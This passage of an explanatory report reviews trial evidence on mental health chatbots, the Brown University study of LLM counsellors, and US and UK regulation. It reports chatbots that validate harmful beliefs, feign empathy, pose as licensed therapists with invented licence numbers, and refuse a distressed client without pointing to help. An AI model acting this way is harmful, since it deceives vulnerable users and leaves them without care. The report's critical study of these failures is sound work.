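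The Stockholm trial partly supports them, because its online course included exposure and reduced social anxiety even in people who had no feedback. So a program with no therapist present can treat anxiety if it gets people to do the exercises. But the course set the exposure homework, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that improvises it.

In Gong's review, the improvement in anxiety was 0.15 for people with only depression or anxiety, which could be due to chance, and 0.41 for those who also had another problem such as headaches, arthritis or stress. Nobody has a good explanation for this gap, which may come from differences between the trials that have nothing to do with the patients' other problems.

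So far, the newer chatbots don't seem to do better than the older ones. Sohn, Gong and Yuan each compared the two kinds and found no significant difference for depression. In Gong's review, the rule-based chatbots had a larger effect on anxiety (0.33 versus 0.16), but the difference could be due to chance. The reviewers also classify the programs differently. Yuan and Zhang count the Chinese chatbot XiaoE as generative, while Sohn counts it as a program that retrieves stored replies. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* that few trials have compared the two kinds directly.

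### How good the trials are

Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of their 39 trials at high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew whether they had a chatbot and also scored their own symptoms. People who have used a new app for a month may want to believe it worked, and people put on a waiting list may report feeling worse because they are disappointed. Drug trials avoid this problem with dummy pills, but a trial can't hide from participants that they are talking to a chatbot. Clinicians who don't know which group a patient was in could rate the symptoms instead, but very few of the trials arranged this.

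Reviewers disagree even about how flawed the trials are. Ten of the 11 trials in Huang's review are also in Sohn's, and both teams used the same rating tool. Huang and colleagues rated none of them at high risk of bias. Sohn and colleagues gave that rating to all but four of the trials in their review, so they must have given it to at least six of the shared ten.

In these reviews, the effect was larger against active controls than against passive ones, although a stronger control group ought to shrink it. In Yuan's review, the effect was 0.53 against books and 0.19 against waiting lists. In Gong's, the effect on depression was 0.60 against active controls and 0.49 against passive ones. The trials that used books were mostly small studies of students and other young adults, while the big Malawian trial used a waiting list, so the kind of participant may explain the difference. An e-book may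 also hardly be a treatment, and a student who signs up to try a chatbot and gets a document to read may be more disappointed than one who is promised the chatbot later.

People who drop out cause more trouble. In Gong's review, an average of 22% left, and more than half the trials analysed only those who stayed. Suppose a chatbot has no effect whatever. In each group of 100 people, 50 get better by 6 points on their own and 50 don't change, so the true average is 3 points in both groups. Now suppose 40 of those who aren't improving give up on the chatbot, while everyone on the waiting list stays because they are still hoping for treatment:

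waiting list: (50 × 6 + 50 × 0) ÷ 100 = 3 points

chatbot: (50 × 6 + 10 × 0) ÷ 60 = 5 points

The useless chatbot now appears to improve scores by 2 points, more than the 1.6 points that Sohn's average represents. Researchers can reduce this error by including everyone they randomised and estimating the missing scores, as Kuta and colleagues did, but the estimates rest on assumptions about the people who dropped out.

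Small trials that find little effect may never be published. Sohn and colleagues found signs of this for depression. When Huang and colleagues allowed for unpublished trials, their estimate fell from 0.46 to 0.13. Gong and colleagues found no such signs. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which pooled 21 studies in adolescents and young adults, found some asymmetry in the results, but correcting for it left the effect of about 0.35 almost unchanged. Methods for detecting and correcting for unpublished trials work badly when trials differ as much as these do, so the size of the problem remains unclear.

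The trials are also short. Over half of those in Gong's depression analysis lasted four weeks or less, and only nine measured depression again later. By then, the effect on depression had dropped from 0.55 to 0.32, and the effect on anxiety was no longer significant. Only one trial in the review followed people for as long as six months. Depression often comes back, so a treatment that helps for a month may leave someone no better off a year later. Shoshani's three-month results are more encouraging than most, but they include only the students who were still responding.

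A positive average can also include trials in which the chatbot did nothing. Gong and colleagues calculated that the true effect on depression in a new, similar trial would probably fall between 1.23 in the chatbot's favour and 0.13 against it. A health service that buys a chatbot because of the average effect could therefore find that it does very little for its own patients. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low, and as very low for lasting effects on anxiety.

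Harm is the weakest part of the record. Sohn and colleagues found that 23 of the 39 trials reported no systematic monitoring of safety. Those that do look are usually too small to find anything uncommon. Kuta and colleagues recorded no safety incidents among the 104 people assigned to ChatMind or ChatGPT. When a study of n people sees no cases of something, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n:

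3 ÷ 104 = 2.9%

Even if the chatbot seriously harmed one user in a hundred, there was a fair chance that this trial would record no serious harm. Researchers also exclude most of the people who are most likely to be harmed, but anyone can use a general-purpose chatbot.

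## Who is responsible for a chatbot's care

A licensed therapist owes every patient duties enforced by law and professional codes, but it is often unclear who owes those duties when a chatbot gives the care.

### The duties of a licensed therapist

The American Psychological Association's code requires psychologists to work within the limits of their training and to refer patients they are not equipped to treat. A company can usually release a chatbot without showing that it is competent, unless the company wants the chatbot approved as a medical device. *The opportunities and risks of large language models in mental health* (2024) argues for assessing an LLM's competence and continuing to check it, since a company may replace the model at any time.

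A therapist's duty of confidentiality prevents them from telling a client's employer what the client said about colleagues. HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, applies to clinics, insurers and the firms that handle their data, but generally not to a company whose chatbot people download themselves. The company's privacy policy largely determines what it may do with their messages.

A therapist also has to obtain informed consent by explaining the treatment, its risks and the alternatives. Chatbot users typically accept terms of service that few read. *The opportunities and risks of large language models in mental health* adds that patients should not lose access to care for refusing AI.

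If a man tells his therapist that his family would be better off without him, she has to act, and may be held responsible if she doesn't. A chatbot may show him a helpline, but often no human learns what he wrote.

A licensing board can investigate a complaint against a therapist and revoke her licence, but a chatbot has no licence. Users can complain to the company or sue it, and several families have sued after a death. A lawsuit, however, comes after the harm and costs far more than a complaint to a board.

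If a clinic supplies the chatbot, the clinic and its staff still owe the patient their usual duties. If someone with depression chooses a general-purpose chatbot on their own, the company owes them roughly what it owes any customer. That person then has to judge whether the advice is sound and whether they are in danger, which is hard to do when depressed.

### The Brown University study

Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, compared chatbots' behaviour with professional codes, mainly the APA's. Over 18 months, seven peer counsellors trained in CBT techniques wrote instructions for LLMs and tested them on themselves in 110 sessions. They met weekly to discuss what went wrong. They used models ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4, as well as versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3.

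The researchers also had an LLM write replies to what clients had said in 27 published sessions with human peer counsellors. Three licensed psychologists judged these replies. The team then listed 15 risks in five groups, based on the psychologists' and counsellors' comments.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the user's experience |
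| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Lecturing; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly suggesting that users cause their own problems |
| Deceptive empathy | Using phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Harming users who know too little to spot mistakes; mishandling crises; failing to refer people to experts; abandoning users |

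In one session, a client believed that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot called this a heavy burden and never questioned whether it was true. In another, a client wrote that days like this made them feel lonely and depressed. The chatbot replied that it couldn't help and that they should talk to a professional or someone they trusted, but it gave no helpline. One psychologist pointed out that the client had been describing rejection and that the chatbot had rejected them again.

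*PsychEthicsBench* (2026), which tested models against Australian professional ethics, likewise concluded that refusing to answer is not enough to meet a professional's obligations. Many of the models mentioned American services, such as suicide hotlines, although their instructions specified Australia. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) describes a similar test based on Chinese mental health law and ethics codes.

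Brown University's press release *New study* (2025) said that chatbots "systematically violate" ethical standards. The study shows violations with several models and many different instructions, but not how often they occurred. The peer counsellors were looking for faults, and everyone knew a program had written the replies. In the 27 simulated sessions, the LLM was answering clients who had been talking to someone else, so it could not follow its own plan. The models are now old, and the list of violations can't show whether human peer counsellors would have done better.

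Some of the 15 risks are also not clear breaches of a code. Iftikhar and colleagues count any "I understand" from a chatbot as deceptive, but it is deceptive only if users take it as a claim to have feelings. A user's inability to spot bad advice is a good reason to regulate chatbots, but it isn't something the chatbot did. The study is most useful as a checklist for developers reviewing transcripts.

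### State laws in the United States

American states license therapists, and several have used that power to restrict chatbots. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) quotes the statutes, although Moen's company makes its own app. *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) compares the laws of the first three states to act, all in 2025.

| State | What the law forbids | What it allows | Maximum fine per violation |
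|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Paperwork; treatment plans that a professional approves; products sold only as self-help | $10,000 |
| Nevada | Offering AI programmed to provide mental health care; implying that AI is a therapist | Paperwork that a clinician checks | $15,000 |
| Utah | Selling what users type or using it to target advertisements | Mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI | $2,500 |

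The Illinois law restricts therapists as well as companies. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), licensed professionals may not let AI detect clients' emotions or "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". Nevada's law also covers schools, which may not use AI as a counsellor or psychologist.

Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI before the first conversation, after any gap of seven days, and whenever a user asks. A company that files a detailed safety policy with the state gains a defence if someone accuses it of practising therapy without a licence.

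Disclosure is easy to provide, but it doesn't improve the treatment. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a Character.AI persona called "Therapist" that had taken part in more than 40 million conversations. It claimed to be a licensed counsellor, above a small notice that users should treat everything it wrote as fiction. Utah's limits on selling and using data help users more, because they provide part of the confidentiality a therapist would owe them.

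*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as well as Illinois and Nevada. The total of seven is slightly misleading because Tennessee's law, as Moen reads it, only stops companies from advertising or presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional. The other laws go further. Maine's, for example, treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Becker's says Rhode Island's law starts in January 2027, while Moen says it has been in force since June 2026.

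California's legislature passed a similar ban by 74 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he found it too broad. The bill would have let a program add up a patient's PHQ-9 answers but required a professional to interpret the total. Newsom did sign a law that brings health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality rules and bars AI from independently doing work reserved for licensed clinicians.

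A larger group of laws covers companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. Moen counts twelve such laws in eleven states. They require a notice that the user is talking to AI and a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services. New York's law, in force since November 2025, carries fines of up to $15,000 a day. According to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), the state also banned a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18 in October 2026, and the ban takes effect in January. These laws require products that don't claim to provide therapy to meet one of a therapist's duties, which is to act when someone is in danger.

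States can also use older laws. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence. According to Lopopolo, a state investigator posing as a patient met a character called Emilie, which claimed to be a psychiatrist, gave an invalid licence number and offered to assess whether medication might help. This approach works well against chatbots that impersonate clinicians, but not against those that give equally bad advice without doing so.

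### Federal regulators, the APA and the end of Woebot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. A company therefore needs the agency's permission to sell a chatbot for "depression", but may not need it to sell a similar chatbot for "well-being". A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside the rules because its maker doesn't present it as a treatment, even if millions of people use it as one. When the FDA consulted outside experts on these products in November 2025, it had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

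Woebot, one of the most studied therapy chatbots, closed on 30 June 2025. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the expense and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. The company wanted to move from prewritten replies to LLMs, but the agency had not worked out how to assess them. This is Darcy's own account, and competition from free general-purpose chatbots probably contributed too. ChatGPT, which did not have to be tested as a treatment, stayed available.

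In early 2025 the APA urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists. In a health advisory that November, it warned people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps in place of a qualified professional, and called for better evidence and regulation. The Consumer Federation of America filed a separate complaint with the FTC and with the attorneys general and licensing boards of every state. The federation accused Character.AI and Meta of hosting characters that impersonated therapists, invented licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality.

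In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on children. Vaile Wright, a psychologist who leads the APA's work on health care innovation, said in Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025) that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws. Moen found no federal statute on AI therapy as of October 2026.

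### The United Kingdom

Britain does not license psychotherapists, so it could not easily copy the Illinois law. British law reserves titles such as "clinical psychologist" for people on an official register, but anyone may call themselves a psychotherapist or counsellor. Many therapists belong to voluntary bodies such as BACP, which can expel them but can't stop them from practising.

Britain relies more on regulating the software. Under 2025 guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, a mental health app counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose and it does more than simple tasks such as displaying information. The maker must then provide evidence that the app is safe and performs as intended, and must report serious incidents. Limbic obtained certification in 2023 for a chatbot that gathers information from NHS patients before a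 clinician assesses them. The British rules, like the FDA's, depend heavily on what a company says its product is for. Ash's makers withdrew it from the UK because they were unsure how the rules applied to it, while general-purpose chatbots stayed on the market.

### Whether bans protect patients

A person without a licence can't practise as a psychologist in Illinois even if her clients recover, and supporters of bans see no reason to be more lenient with a company. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* aims to protect the public from "unlicensed or unqualified providers", including unregulated AI. A ban also means the state doesn't have to prove that a particular chatbot harmed a particular patient, which is very difficult.

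The comparison is weaker than it seems because researchers can test a chatbot directly, and the same version can then serve everyone. States can't test every therapist's results, which is partly why they license therapists based on training and supervised experience. A chatbot can't obtain a licence however well it does in trials, so under these bans a licensed professional would still have to conduct the therapy even if the chatbot proved as effective as a therapist in a large non-inferiority trial.

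The bans may also restrict the wrong products. Nevada's law covers AI "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care. That describes Therabot much better than ChatGPT, though Therabot was tested in a randomised trial and staff monitored its conversations. Illinois exempts products sold only as self-help, so a company may be able to stay within the law by changing its advertising. People in Illinois can still talk to ChatGPT about their depression, as long as nobody offers it to them as therapy. If a ban removes a purpose-built chatbot, its users may switch to a general-purpose one, as many of the former Ash users surveyed did.

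Supporters of these laws can reply that patients have lost little so far. Few purpose-built chatbots have good trials behind them, the average benefit is small, and legislators can amend the laws if better evidence arrives. This reply is reasonable as long as researchers can still produce that evidence. An Illinois General Assembly bill would create a limited exemption for clinical research, which suggests that some legislators think the ban may hinder that research.

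A law could instead set conditions based on what a chatbot does. It might require trial evidence before a company claims its chatbot treats depression, and crisis procedures and privacy rules for any chatbot that many people use for emotional support. The rules for emotional support would cover ChatGPT, which most of the bans don't. Such a law would be harder to enforce than a ban, because officials would have to judge a company's evidence and safeguards instead of checking for a licence.

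### Supervised use

A therapist could also use a chatbot for part of the treatment and remain responsible for the whole. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, describes one version in Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). A patient leaves a session with an exposure exercise to do at home, and a chatbot guides them through it. If the man who eats lunch in his car had to eat with his colleagues on Thursday, a chatbot could help him prepare that morning and ask him afterwards what happened. His therapist would read the conversation before their next session.

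The Illinois law seems to forbid this even though a licensed therapist assigned the chatbot, because the chatbot would be communicating therapeutically with a client. The man could use ChatGPT for the same exercise on his own, but his therapist could not give him a better-tested program and monitor his progress.

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, Limbic researchers led by Jessica McFadyen tested this sort of home practice with people who were not in therapy. They randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to the Limbic Care app or to a digital workbook with the same CBT lessons and exercises. They excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm.

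| Over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Average time spent | 61 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Fall in anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Fall in depression (PHQ-9) | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |

People used the app far more than the workbook, but app users did not improve more. The gap in use may be smaller than it appears, because 10% of the workbook group printed their copy and the researchers couldn't track what they did with it. Even so, the result suggests that time spent with a chatbot is not a reliable sign that it works. App users who chose its structured sessions improved more on anxiety than other app users, but because they selected themselves, the sessions may not explain the difference. Both groups ended the trial more inclined to try human therapy than when they started, which may reassure people who fear that chatbots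 will draw patients away from therapists.

The paper also contains a little evidence from real therapy. To decide how many participants they needed, the researchers looked at 240 NHS patients having CBT at a service that offered the app. The 147 who had logged in and the 93 who never had differed by 0.8 points in how much their anxiety changed and by 6 percentage points in missed appointments, presumably in favour of the app users. But patients who install an app their service recommends are probably also more likely to turn up for appointments. A service could measure the app's effect much better by offering it to a random half of its patients.

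Supervision also takes time. Limbic's users spent about ten minutes a week on the app, so a therapist with 30 such patients would have up to five hours of material to review each week. If she read three times as fast as they used it, that would take her 100 minutes. Therabot's users spent more than six hours with it, or about 45 minutes a week over eight weeks:

30 patients × 45 minutes ÷ 3 = 450 minutes, or 7.5 hours a week

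Few therapists could spend a full working day reviewing chatbot conversations. A service could have software pick out the worrying ones, as Kai's makers do, but then patients' safety depends on the software catching them. Reviewers may also become careless if, like the psychologist in the Stockholm trial, they never find anything to change.

A supervising therapist also needs the power to overrule the software. Newsom vetoed the therapy ban and, on the same day, a bill that would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding an AI system's recommendation. Without that protection, an employer could hold a therapist responsible for a chatbot's care while pressing her to accept its advice.

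Many patients already use a chatbot alongside therapy without supervision, and most of those surveyed had not told their therapist. The APA's *Discussing AI use in therapy* advises clinicians on raising the subject. A therapist who asks at the first session which chatbots a patient uses, and what for, can start supervising that use without new software or a change in the law.
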